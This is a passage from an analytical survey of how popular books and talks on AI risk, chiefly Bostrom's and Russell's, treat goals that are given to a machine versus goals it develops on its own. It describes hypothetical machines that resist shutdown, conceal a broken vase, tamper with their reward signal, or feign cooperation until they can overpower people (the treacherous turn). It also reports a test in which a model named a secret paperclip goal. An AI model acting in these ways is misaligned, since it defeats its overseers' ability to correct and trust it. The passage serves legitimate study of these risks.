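# Given goals and self-arising goals in popular books and talks on AI risk

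## Where a machine's goals can come from

Much research on AI risk deals with machines that plan and act on their own, and with how they could end up working against the people who built them. Since 2014, books and talks have brought the subject to a wide public, above all those by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bostrom and Russell usually start their explanation with a goal that people give to a machine. People state the goal badly, the machine pursues it as stated, and the outcome is one nobody wanted, as with King Midas and his wish for gold.

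A machine could also end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Even recent teaching material does not separate this case from one in which the machine pursues a goal it was given. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, first describes misaligned systems as ones that "work exactly as programmed" and still pursue the wrong thing. A few pages later, it includes systems that learn goals in conflict with human values. These are different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

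A *given objective* is a goal that people state, program or reward because they want the machine to pursue it. A *specification* is the statement of that objective in a form the machine can use. An account of AI risk has a *specification-centred framing* if the main problem it describes is the content of the given objective. A *self-arising goal* is a goal the machine has that nobody gave it. People may have supplied most of its causes by choosing the data and the training method, but they didn't choose the goal itself.

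### Writing a goal in and rewarding a behaviour

An objective, in the most general sense, is a standard by which some results count as better than others. One way to give a machine an objective is to write it into the program as a *utility function*, a rule $U$ that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The program then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

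$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$. The program uses $U$ every time it chooses an action. A traditional chess program works roughly like this: people define checkmate and design an algorithm that pursues it (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a United States Senate forum).

Most current systems come about differently. Engineers start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and *training* is the automatic procedure that adjusts them. In reinforcement learning the procedure relies on a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what the system has just done. A simple version of the adjustment is

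$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $G$ is the total reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. In words, actions that preceded a lot of reward become more probable. Reward enters only as a multiplier in the adjustment. The trained network need not contain the reward function at all, and if the engineers delete it once training is over, the network goes on behaving as before.

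Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a household robot puts rubbish in the bin. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses a very similar case to argue against concluding that the robot now has the goal of getting the button pressed. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were mostly about recognising, gripping and carrying rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no motive to seize it, because the earlier presses did not strengthen thoughts about the button.

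Some theorems appear to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replies that their conditions fail outside small artificial worlds. For example, a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Byrnes (2022, revised 2026) raises a harder objection in *The technical alignment problem*. He points out that wanting reward for its own sake is consistent with any history of rewards, so the history cannot rule it out. Similarly, a robot that loses points for lying may learn to avoid lying or may learn to avoid getting caught. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. The two disagree about which goal a trained system will probably acquire, but neither thinks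 the reward function determines that goal, which is enough to show that rewarding a behaviour differs from writing in a goal.

### Two questions about alignment

If a trained system's goal can differ from the one its trainers rewarded, two things can go wrong separately. Their standard names come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper first distinguishes what a process has optimized a thing to do from what the thing itself optimizes for. A designer has optimized a bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. In the paper, a system counts as an optimizer only if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

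Training may produce such a system, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They call the criterion used in training the *base objective* and the criterion inside the system the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective or, loosely, of giving the system the right objective. *Inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective or, loosely, of getting the trained system to pursue the objective it was given.

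Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that learns to run mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, so training doesn't favor one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the doors or, just as skilfully, for the red objects. Researchers have since trained systems that fail in this way, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and produced people who may decide to have no children. They don't expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny, but it does show that a selection process can produce a goal-directed creature whose goals differ from the standard used to select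 it.

The household robot can fail on the outer question alone. Suppose its owners reward it for every item it drops into the bin. It learns exactly that goal, so when there is nothing left to pick up, it tips the bin out and fills it again. The mistake was in the owners' choice of reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common source of such mistakes: reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Here the owners wanted a clean floor and valued a full bin only as a sign of one.

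The division between outer and inner alignment has limits. Byrnes considers a system that has learned to predict perfectly how much reward each plan will bring. By his definition it is inner-aligned, and for that reason it will rate highly a plan to tamper with its own reward signal. He keeps the two terms as a starting point but does not expect the two problems to have unrelated solutions. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for an outer objective that would be safe to maximize, since training probably won't produce a system that maximizes it. The division is still useful for sorting popular accounts. Those that focus on specifying the right objective address the outer question and mostly assume that the machine will pursue whatever objective it receives.

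### Goals that nobody gave

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) contains the best-known version of the idea that a capable machine could have almost any goal. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not make any particular goal easy to install.

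A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), an early blog commentary on Bostrom's book, describes final goals as the agent's reason for being, which everything else it does serves. The blogger understood Bostrom to assume that people could program such goals into a superintelligent machine. A final goal programmed in this way would be a given goal. But a machine can also develop several other kinds of goals that nobody gave it.

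An **instrumental subgoal** is something a machine seeks because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain subgoals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources.

Suppose a robot's owners give it a sensible goal, a clean floor, and one of them reaches for the off switch when the job is half done. The robot rolls out of reach because it can't finish cleaning if it is off. Nobody gave it the goal of staying on, which arose from the goal of cleaning the floor. A more modest task doesn't necessarily prevent such goals. Bostrom writes that an agent that had to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, provided that doing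 so had no downside for it. Byrnes limits the argument to agents with preferences about the future, especially the distant future, and notes that an agent may have other kinds of preferences as well. He also distinguishes instrumental self-preservation, like that of an exhausted novelist who refuses to die before the book is done, from wanting to live because life is wonderful.

Instrumental subgoals complicate the charge that popular books ignore self-arising goals, because they fit easily into a story about a badly stated objective. An author can describe a machine that resists shutdown and gathers resources, which are goals nobody gave it, and still trace them to a goal that somebody did. A reader who objects that the field ignores self-arising goals must therefore mean some other kind.

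**Learned goals.** A learned goal is the goal a trained system actually pursues, and it counts as self-arising where it differs from the one its trainers rewarded. Suppose the cleaning robot's owners get the reward right this time, with a point for every piece of rubbish removed and a heavy penalty if anything else goes missing. In the flats where the robot trained, all the rubbish was crumpled paper and no other paper was lying about, so it learned to put paper in the bin. In its new home it throws out the post and the children's drawings and leaves banana skins on the floor. Rewording the objective would not have prevented this, because the wording was already right, but training in more varied flats might have.

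**Goals absorbed by imitating people.** Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict human text. In his statement to the Senate forum, Russell otherwise describes objectives as things people typically provide, but he treats these models as a worse case because nobody knows what their objectives are, and they may take on human ones from the people they imitate. If our robot runs on such a model and breaks a vase, it may hide the pieces to avoid blame, as servants do in many novels. It would have picked up the wish to avoid blame from the text it learned to predict. Its owners never rewarded concealment, and it did not mistake one rewarded thing for another, the way it did with the paper.

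Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe one way a machine could acquire goals. To predict a story well, a model must represent what its characters want. Later training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, which keeps traits of the people and fictional machines it resembles. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, asked one of its models what set it apart from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model then named that goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that any part of the later training encouraged this answer, and they attribute it to familiar stories about AI takeover. Because the researchers supplied the premise of a secret goal and the model filled in a likely one, the test is better evidence of where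 a goal could come from than of a goal the model holds in ordinary use.

The researchers leave open whether a model has aims beyond those of the assistant character it plays. Some views give the underlying model aims of its own, while the opposite view treats it as neutral and attributes aims only to the character. In one test, the researchers had a model continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other, although it was writing the user's lines. Across many variants, the pre-trained version of the model stayed near even odds. Later training had therefore made the assistant's preferences affect text outside the assistant's own lines, but the researchers do not think such results settle which view is right.

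A machine that can reflect on its own goals might revise them or adopt new ones. Suppose a robot's goal is to do what its owners want, and it starts with a crude picture of people. Then it learns that one owner wants to give up smoking but also wants the cigarettes left on the table. "What the owners want" no longer has a single meaning. The robot decides to do what they would want after calm thought, and throws the cigarettes away. Byrnes calls this sort of event an *ontological crisis*, in which the agent rebuilds part of its picture of the world and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning there. He notes that this could happen after years of faultless service.

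Bostrom lists other reasons an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it, or it might already have the goal of becoming more compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal to save storage space. But he also argues that an agent has a reason to keep its goals, since it will do less for its current goals if it has different ones tomorrow. Byrnes likewise expects a machine that wants to obey the law to end up wanting to keep that desire, though he notes that people's desires often conflict with their wishes about what to desire. Both writers argue from thought experiments and human cases, which makes this the most speculative of the four kinds. It is also the closest to what people usually mean when they say that a machine might decide for itself what it wants.

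The best-known popular works appeared over eleven years:

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (book)
- 2015: Nick Bostrom, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (talk)
- 2017: Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (book)
- 2017: Stuart Russell, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (talk)
- 2019: Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* (book)
- 2020: Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem* (book)
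- 2021: Stuart Russell, *Living with Artificial Intelligence* (BBC Reith Lectures)
- 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (book)

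## Bostrom's Superintelligence: perverse instantiation and value loading

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the earliest book on the list, is about machines far more intelligent than any person. Bostrom argues that the first such machine could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. The outcome would then depend on the machine's final goals. He describes in chapter 8 how a goal that looks harmless could end in disaster, and in chapter 12 he goes through the ways programmers might give a machine a better one.

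### Literal solutions

Most failed AI projects would do little harm. A company might run out of money, or build a machine that never becomes very clever. Bostrom calls such failures benign. A malignant failure causes an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what could have made its future worthwhile. It can happen only once, because nobody gets to try again. The project must also have got a great deal right, since a weak machine with a bad goal can't do that much damage.

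One kind of malignant failure is *perverse instantiation*, in which the machine satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Suppose the goal is "make us smile". The programmers may be picturing a machine that tells jokes, but the machine paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile, which satisfies the goal more fully than jokes would. The programmers then add the condition that the machine must not directly interfere with facial muscles. Now the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, and people smile just as constantly. The condition ruled out one method but did not change how success was measured, so the machine used the next best method.

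Bostrom next supposes that the programmers somehow manage to define happiness and give the machine the goal "make us happy", since people mostly care about smiles as a sign of happiness. The machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. He adds that electrodes would be inefficient for a really capable machine. It could copy people's minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one ecstatic minute and replay it endlessly on fast hardware. If the copies count as "us", this produces far more happiness than electrodes could.

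Bostrom considers two more revised goals. A machine whose goal is to avoid the pangs of a bad conscience removes the part of itself that produces guilt. A machine whose goal is to maximize its future reward seizes control of the reward signal and sets it to the maximum, which is known as *wireheading*.

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine may well know that nobody meant for it to pursue its goal in these ways. But its programmers gave it the final goal of making people happy, not of doing what they had in mind. Knowing their intentions helps the machine mainly because it can pretend to share them until it is too strong to stop.

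Bostrom's examples illustrate a more general worry that even if people search hard for a perverse solution and find none, a cleverer machine might still find one. This makes it hard to say what would count as a safe goal. John Danaher, a philosopher who worked through the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, admitted that he didn't know what to make of this. Outlandish possibilities might or might not become likely once a machine is advanced enough, and he found it difficult to say what standard an argument about them should meet.

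A machine can produce exactly the result people wanted and still cause harm by how it gets there. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It produces a sound proof, but to do so it turns the Solar System into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. He calls this failure *infrastructure profusion*.

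A limited task need not prevent this: Bostrom's agent that had to make only 32 paperclips could still go on recounting them. Suppose the machine has written a proof and thinks the proof is correct with probability $p$. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, stopping has an expected utility of $p$. If more hardware would let it catch a few more possible errors and raise that probability by a tiny amount $\delta$, then

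$$EU(\text{keep checking}) = p + \delta > p = EU(\text{stop})$$

A sensible machine is never completely certain that it has achieved its goal, so it can always raise the probability of success by some $\delta$, and the goal includes no penalty for harming others.

Bostrom also considers a machine that accepts the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This might work, but the first plan it finds could be the one that maximizes the chance of success, and then it would build as much hardware as before. He leaves open the possibility of a solution, and mentions that goals that penalize wide-ranging effects on the world might avoid the problem.

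The remaining malignant failure Bostrom describes is *mind crime*. A machine might simulate trillions of conscious people to study psychology, then delete them when it has learned enough. One participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of these pages, objected that mind crime doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of malignant, because it leaves actual humans alive and could easily happen twice.

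### Why nobody can simply write the right goal down

Avoiding these failures requires choosing a better goal and getting it into the machine. Bostrom calls the second task the *value-loading problem*. The most direct approach would be to list every possible world and give each a value. This is feasible for noughts and crosses, which has nine squares with three possible contents each, and so at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions. But a room described by only 300 yes-or-no facts has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

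A utility function calculates the value of a world from a rule, so the programmer doesn't have to list every possible world and its value. Suppose a programmer wants the machine to value worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. A philosopher's definition in terms of enjoyment and human nature uses words that also need to be defined. Bostrom says the definition must ultimately be written in terms of things a computer already has, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

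He compares this with vision. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless, but the brain does an enormous amount of processing to turn signals from the eye into a scene with a jar in it. Human values likewise seem simple because people don't notice the complexity behind them. Bostrom concludes that writing out a complete utility function might work for someone who wanted only the digits of pi, but is "hopelessly out of reach" for any plausible human value in a machine that acts on its own.

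*Superintelligence 20*, the same reading group's guide to chapter 12, quotes Bostrom on why programmers should not wait to load values until the machine understands people well enough to be told what they want. An unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any human value, but a superintelligent one may be able to resist a change to its goals. The programmers therefore have to load the values before the machine can resist, and possibly before it can understand them.

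### Eight methods of loading values

Bostrom considers eight methods, which differ in whether programmers write the machine's goal, select it, let the machine learn it or copy it from people. In the first, *explicit representation*, programmers write the whole goal. He thinks it may still be useful for limiting a machine's activities and ambitions.

In *evolutionary selection*, a program generates many candidate designs with random variations, tests them, keeps those that score well and repeats the process. The resulting machine has its goals because designs with those goals passed the test, not because anyone wrote them. Bostrom objects that a powerful search can find designs that pass the test in ways nobody expected. In one experiment, researchers had a program evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that engineers thought it needed. The winning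 design turned the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Bostrom also worries that evolving human-like minds would involve creating and discarding many that can suffer.

Bostrom denies that a machine learns new final goals through reinforcement learning. A program that learns backgammon gets better at estimating which positions lead to a win, but those are only estimates of what is useful. So far as such a machine has a final goal, he thinks that goal is always to maximize reward, so a capable one would probably wirehead. Turner later attacked the assumption that the goal is to maximize reward.

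Bostrom's next method, *associative value accretion*, imitates the way people seem to acquire new final goals. Human genes build a brain that forms the concept of another person's well-being from experience, together with some mechanism that makes the person care about it. In a simpler case, a newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first suitable moving object it sees. Programmers would write a mechanism of this sort, and the machine would learn its goals from its surroundings. Bostrom considers the human mechanism hard to reproduce and doesn't know whether an artificial substitute would work.

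In *motivational scaffolding*, programmers first give the machine a simple goal that they know how to write. Once the machine has developed richer concepts, they use those concepts to write the goal they really want, and replace the first goal with it. They would have to keep the machine weak until the replacement, or make accepting a replacement part of its first goal.

In *value learning*, the final goal never changes and the machine learns what it requires. Bostrom explains this with a letter in a sealed envelope. The machine's goal is to realize the values described in the letter, which it hasn't read. It can still guess, since letters by humans are more likely to ask for less suffering than for lakes covered in plastic shopping bags. Leaving out some technical details, it chooses an action by the rule

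$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid E, a) \sum_U U(w)\, P(\mathcal{V}(U) \mid w)$$

where $w$ is a possible world, $E$ is the machine's evidence and $\mathcal{V}(U)$ is the statement that $U$ is the utility function the letter describes. An ordinary utility maximizer has a single fixed $U$. This machine considers many candidates and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 90% chance that the letter is about suffering and a 10% chance that it is about plastic bags (these numbers are invented). Covering the lakes would score −100 if the letter is about suffering and +10 if it is about plastic bags, for an expected score of $0.9 \times (-100) + 0.1 \times 10 = -89$. Leaving the lakes alone scores 0, so the machine does that, and it has a strong reason to find out what the letter says before doing anything irreversible.

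Value learning could still fail at the part of the goal that points to the letter, which the programmers have to write themselves. If the goal refers to whatever the letter says at any given time, the machine can replace the letter with one whose request is already met, such as that every whole number have a larger one. Bostrom describes two attempts to write this part better and calls both half-baked. In one, the machine would do what it thinks superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want. In the other, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, the goal would be whatever a particular person would choose after thinking about it with unlimited computing power. Bostrom thinks value learning might turn out to be the best of the eight methods, but he regards it as a research program that nobody can use yet.

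The last two methods mostly copy goals that people already have. *Emulation modulation* starts from a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain, and adjusts its motives with something like digital drugs. *Institution design* puts many agents, perhaps emulations, into an organization with strict rules. A few agents receive each upgrade first, and colleagues without it check whether the upgraded agents' motives have been corrupted. In one version, each supervisor watches two subordinates and is watched by a supervisor in turn. Since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, supervision would at most double the number of agents needed. Bostrom admits that, as described, the arrangement resembles a North Korean labour camp, and suggests using volunteers.

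### Goals that nobody chose

The treacherous turn matters most to the charge that the book ignores self-arising goals, because it comes just before perverse instantiation and takes up about as much space. Bostrom argues that developers can't rely on testing a machine in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well, because a machine with bad goals also has reason to behave well in order to be released. In a *treacherous turn*, the machine cooperates while it is weak, as an instrumental subgoal, and stops once people can no longer resist. Bostrom doesn't specify how the machine got its bad goals, and the argument works equally well if it picked them up in training.

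A treacherous turn can happen without a plan made in advance. Bostrom also describes a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it gives helpful answers and earns money, because it knows no better way to please the sponsor. Then it becomes intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. People gave the machine this goal, so the case is a delayed form of perverse instantiation.

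In chapter 10, Bostrom discusses the proposal to build only tools, meaning programs that answer questions or find solutions and have no aims of their own. A program searching for a solution to a hard problem may need to plan the search. If it is capable enough, its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom writes that agent-like behaviour may arise from powerful search "as an unplanned consequence", and suggests that it may be safer to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can see what it is aiming at. He therefore did not think all goal-directed behaviour has to be designed, although the subgoals in his example still serve a criterion that a user supplied.

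Bostrom comes closer to discussing learned goals when he writes about evolutionary search. In the same box as the radio circuit, he describes flour beetles that biologists bred for small populations. The populations shrank, partly because the beetles had fewer young and partly because they ate one another more, though nobody had selected for cannibalism directly. Similarly, a search for a mind with human values could find one that passes the test but has other values.

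Bostrom then writes that programmers could avoid this risk if they could state a search criterion that captured everything they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent is a counterexample, since it could learn the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. Bostrom's claim holds if the criterion applies directly to a mind's goals, but not if it applies only to behaviour in a limited number of tests, as in most training. He saw that selection could produce the wrong goal, but he looked for the remedy in a better specification.

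Value accretion comes closest of the value-loading methods to describing self-arising goals. In his summary of the methods, Bostrom warns that a poor copy of the human mechanism for acquiring values may generalize differently from people and give the machine "unintended final goals". This is what happened to the cleaning robot that learned to collect paper instead of rubbish. But the warning is one sentence in a table, and in the main text he adds only that unintended values might later overwrite the right ones.

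Scaffolding also fails if the machine grows too strong before the programmers replace its temporary first goal. The machine has a reason to protect that goal, as it would any final goal, so it resists the replacement and keeps the goal for good. The programmers wrote the first goal, but resisting its replacement is an instrumental subgoal that nobody gave the machine.

In his pages on institutions, Bostrom writes that repeated upgrades could slowly corrupt a system's goals without any test detecting the change until the system was superintelligent. He also writes that an organization's behaviour need not follow from what its members want. He imagines a totalitarian state that every citizen hates and that survives because it stops them from organizing a revolt.

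In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked Bostrom about a machine that changes its own goals. Ford said he had often heard of machines that pursue a given goal badly, but never of one that simply picks a new goal, as people do all the time. Bostrom repeated his argument that an agent has a reason to keep its goals, and said he expected a sufficiently capable machine to develop ways of keeping them stable. But he granted that at around the human level things "could get scrambled", for example when a machine modifies itself to think better and alters its objective by accident. So he took a change of goals seriously as a possibility for machines that don't yet understand their own workings, and thought it less of a concern for the superintelligent machines his book is mainly about.

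The book has headings for perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and the treacherous turn, but none for goals that arise in training. Value learning takes up about nine of chapter 12's 24 pages and value accretion about two. In *Superintelligence 12*, a participant proposed adding "value drift", in which changes to a machine's code stop it from doing what people asked, to the list of malignant failures. The book does include several kinds of self-arising goals, but a reader who remembers only the named failures and their examples would have little reason to think so.

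### The argument over "code"

Bostrom's language often suggests that programmers type a goal into the machine. He refers to "the code that represents this goal", and he wants any definition of happiness to end in the terms of a programming language. *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length from a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought this resembled arguments from the 1960s that a machine could never be intelligent because it only manipulates registers. Davis also found Bostrom's comparison of ethics with vision odd, because Bostrom assumes that machines will master vision and then uses its difficulty to show that ethics is nearly hopeless.

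Davis expected that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand their morals. He suggested that programmers could then name some admirable dead people, whom the machine couldn't influence, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One member of the reading group replied that the machine could rewrite any books used to specify who those people were. The deeper disagreement is about motivation. Davis saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine to follow a morality it understands, whereas Bostrom thinks a machine could know exactly what people meant and be indifferent to it.

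Danaher's commentary for the IEET mentions a related criticism by Richard Loosemore, who argued that the problem of literal interpretation arises only for one style of AI design, which developers need not use. Danaher presents the chapter as an answer to the objection that careful programming could make a machine safe, so at least one reader took programming to be its subject.

Readers on AI forums have more recently argued over whether language models refute Bostrom. Some think he expected machines to grasp a concept like happiness only once they were superintelligent. Others point to the passage where he says the machine may understand perfectly well what people meant. That passage is about a finished superintelligence. Bostrom writes that programmers should ideally install the right motivation in the less advanced machine that receives the goal "before it becomes capable of fully representing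 human concepts". Language models have changed this part of the problem, because they learn a good deal about what people mean by happiness long before they are superintelligent. Developers can now try to use that knowledge when they specify a goal, but they still have to make the machine pursue the goal, which was Bostrom's main point.

Early in chapter 12, Bostrom rejects the method of having programmers write out human values by hand, and he spends the rest of the chapter on alternatives. One of them, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a machine that tries to do what its programmers were trying to tell it and corrects their typing errors. Through much of the book, Bostrom also assumes that a machine's goal has a definite location. He recommends designs that separate values from beliefs, so that there is "a known place" to inspect the machine's final values. Engineers who train a neural network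 have no such place to look, because any goals it has are spread through its parameters along with everything else it has learned.

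## Russell's "standard model" and his proposed replacement

Stuart Russell also starts from goals that people put into machines. But he objects to the general practice of giving machines fixed goals, whereas Bostrom shows how individual goals could go wrong. Russell calls this practice the *standard model* of AI, and it is the main target of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), he sums it up as people defining the objectives and the machine doing the rest.

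### A definition borrowed from people

Russell traces the standard model to ideas about rational behaviour that long predate computers. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. Later thinkers turned this into the mathematical theory of maximizing expected utility. When AI research began in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a definition of intelligence and settled on judging a machine by how well its choices were likely to serve its goals. A machine doesn't start out with any goals, so somebody has to supply them.

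The objective can take many forms. A route planner receives a destination and a cost for every stretch of road, and it looks for the cheapest way to get there. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number that is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It then looks for a policy $\pi$, or way of acting, that maximizes

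$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts as 8.1. Russell finds the same pattern outside AI. Control theorists minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

A blogger reviewing *Human Compatible* in *Book review* wondered how standard this model is, having seen no consensus of experts promoting it and few people defending it against Russell. A commenter replied that researchers don't claim that anyone should write down human goals with certainty, but that nearly all their algorithms, whether for search, logic or reinforcement learning, assume that somebody has specified the goal. The one exception the commenter knew of was research on human-robot interaction, where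 people had already struggled with objectives that are hard to write down.

The commenter is right about algorithms, but training can produce a system with a different goal from the one specified, like the maze agent that looked for red things. Russell sometimes overlooks this difference. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article based on a chapter of the book, he supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis by pointing out that reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal. But that shows only that people can reward a machine for almost anything.

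The book does touch on the difference. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review by someone who had worked at Russell's research centre for two summers, praises him for discussing how reward differs from utility. According to the reviewer, Russell explains that people don't understand real-world agency well enough to talk coherently about the "purpose" of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. That allows for the possibility that a system learns its own goals, although his main argument is about the objectives people supply.

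### Why a stated objective leaves things out

Russell accepts that the standard model works for puzzles and board games, because the rules define what counts as winning. Most other problems have no such rules. The best medical treatment depends on what patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and a machine doesn't start with this information. People's preferences also concern the whole future, but a stated objective can include only a few features of it. If a hospital gives a machine the objective of getting patients home sooner and leaves out pain, the machine will choose a slightly faster recovery however much pain it causes them.

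The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert society to achieve a goal humans gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may well understand them but has no reason to treat them as problems, because its goal leaves out the human values that make them problems. Bostrom gives much the same answer about a machine that knows its programmers' intentions.

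Russell often uses social media as an example of a bad objective already doing damage. Companies typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes at length a passage of *Human Compatible* in which Russell argues that the algorithm does better by changing people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable than by simply showing them what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

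Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm shows a user 100 articles and she clicks on 30% of moderate ones. Showing her only moderate articles would bring 30 clicks. The algorithm could instead begin with 20 extreme articles, of which she clicks on only 10%, or 2. If these change her tastes so that she clicks on half of the extreme articles that follow, showing her 80 more would bring 40 clicks, for a total of 42. An algorithm that maximizes clicks over a long period might therefore begin with extreme articles, though one that maximizes only the chance of the next click never would.

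The company gave this algorithm the objective of getting clicks, but nobody gave it the goal of making users more extreme. If it has that goal, the goal is an instrumental subgoal, like the cleaning robot's avoidance of the off switch. Even Russell's main example of a badly chosen objective would then include a self-arising goal, though one that follows from the objective people chose.

Russell offers little evidence that algorithms have changed people in this way. In the 2019 article he states it as fact without a source. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites only a *Wired* article that he co-wrote, and says more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. zdgroff didn't doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would manipulate preferences, but expected current ones to gain much more from showing people what they already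 like than from changing their tastes. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation that doesn't require the algorithm to plan ahead. People click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it. Another commenter mentioned that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning to choose notifications, which could in theory create the incentive Russell describes. Nobody in the discussion produced a study showing that an algorithm had changed users' preferences to make them more predictable.

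Russell later took up the question with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they argue that systems trained to do well over a long period have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They want designers to estimate such shifts before releasing a system. This supports Russell's reasoning about incentives, but his claim about what social media has already done to politics needs separate evidence.

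### Three principles and a game

Russell wants to replace the standard model with machines that pursue people's objectives without assuming that they know what those objectives are. He proposes three principles in *Human Compatible* and repeats them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
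2. At first, the machine is unsure what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from how people behave.

Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and doing nothing. *Book review* points out that the principles are guidelines for researchers, and that nobody could simply write them into a machine.

In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but kept assuming that it knows its objective. Russell calls this a huge blind spot. *Book review* is less critical, arguing that uncertainty about objectives would complicate present systems without any clear benefit.

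Researchers could also ignore uncertainty about the objective for a mathematical reason. Suppose a cooking robot thinks a dish is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to a guest. If it can't find out which, it can treat the dish as worth the average, +1, and behave as it would if it were certain. But if it can ask the guest, it can serve the dish only when the guest wants it, and a robot that kept only the average would have no reason to ask.

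Russell and his colleagues study such situations as *assistance games*, which they originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest version has one human and one robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but the robot's job is to maximize it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches and interacts with the human.

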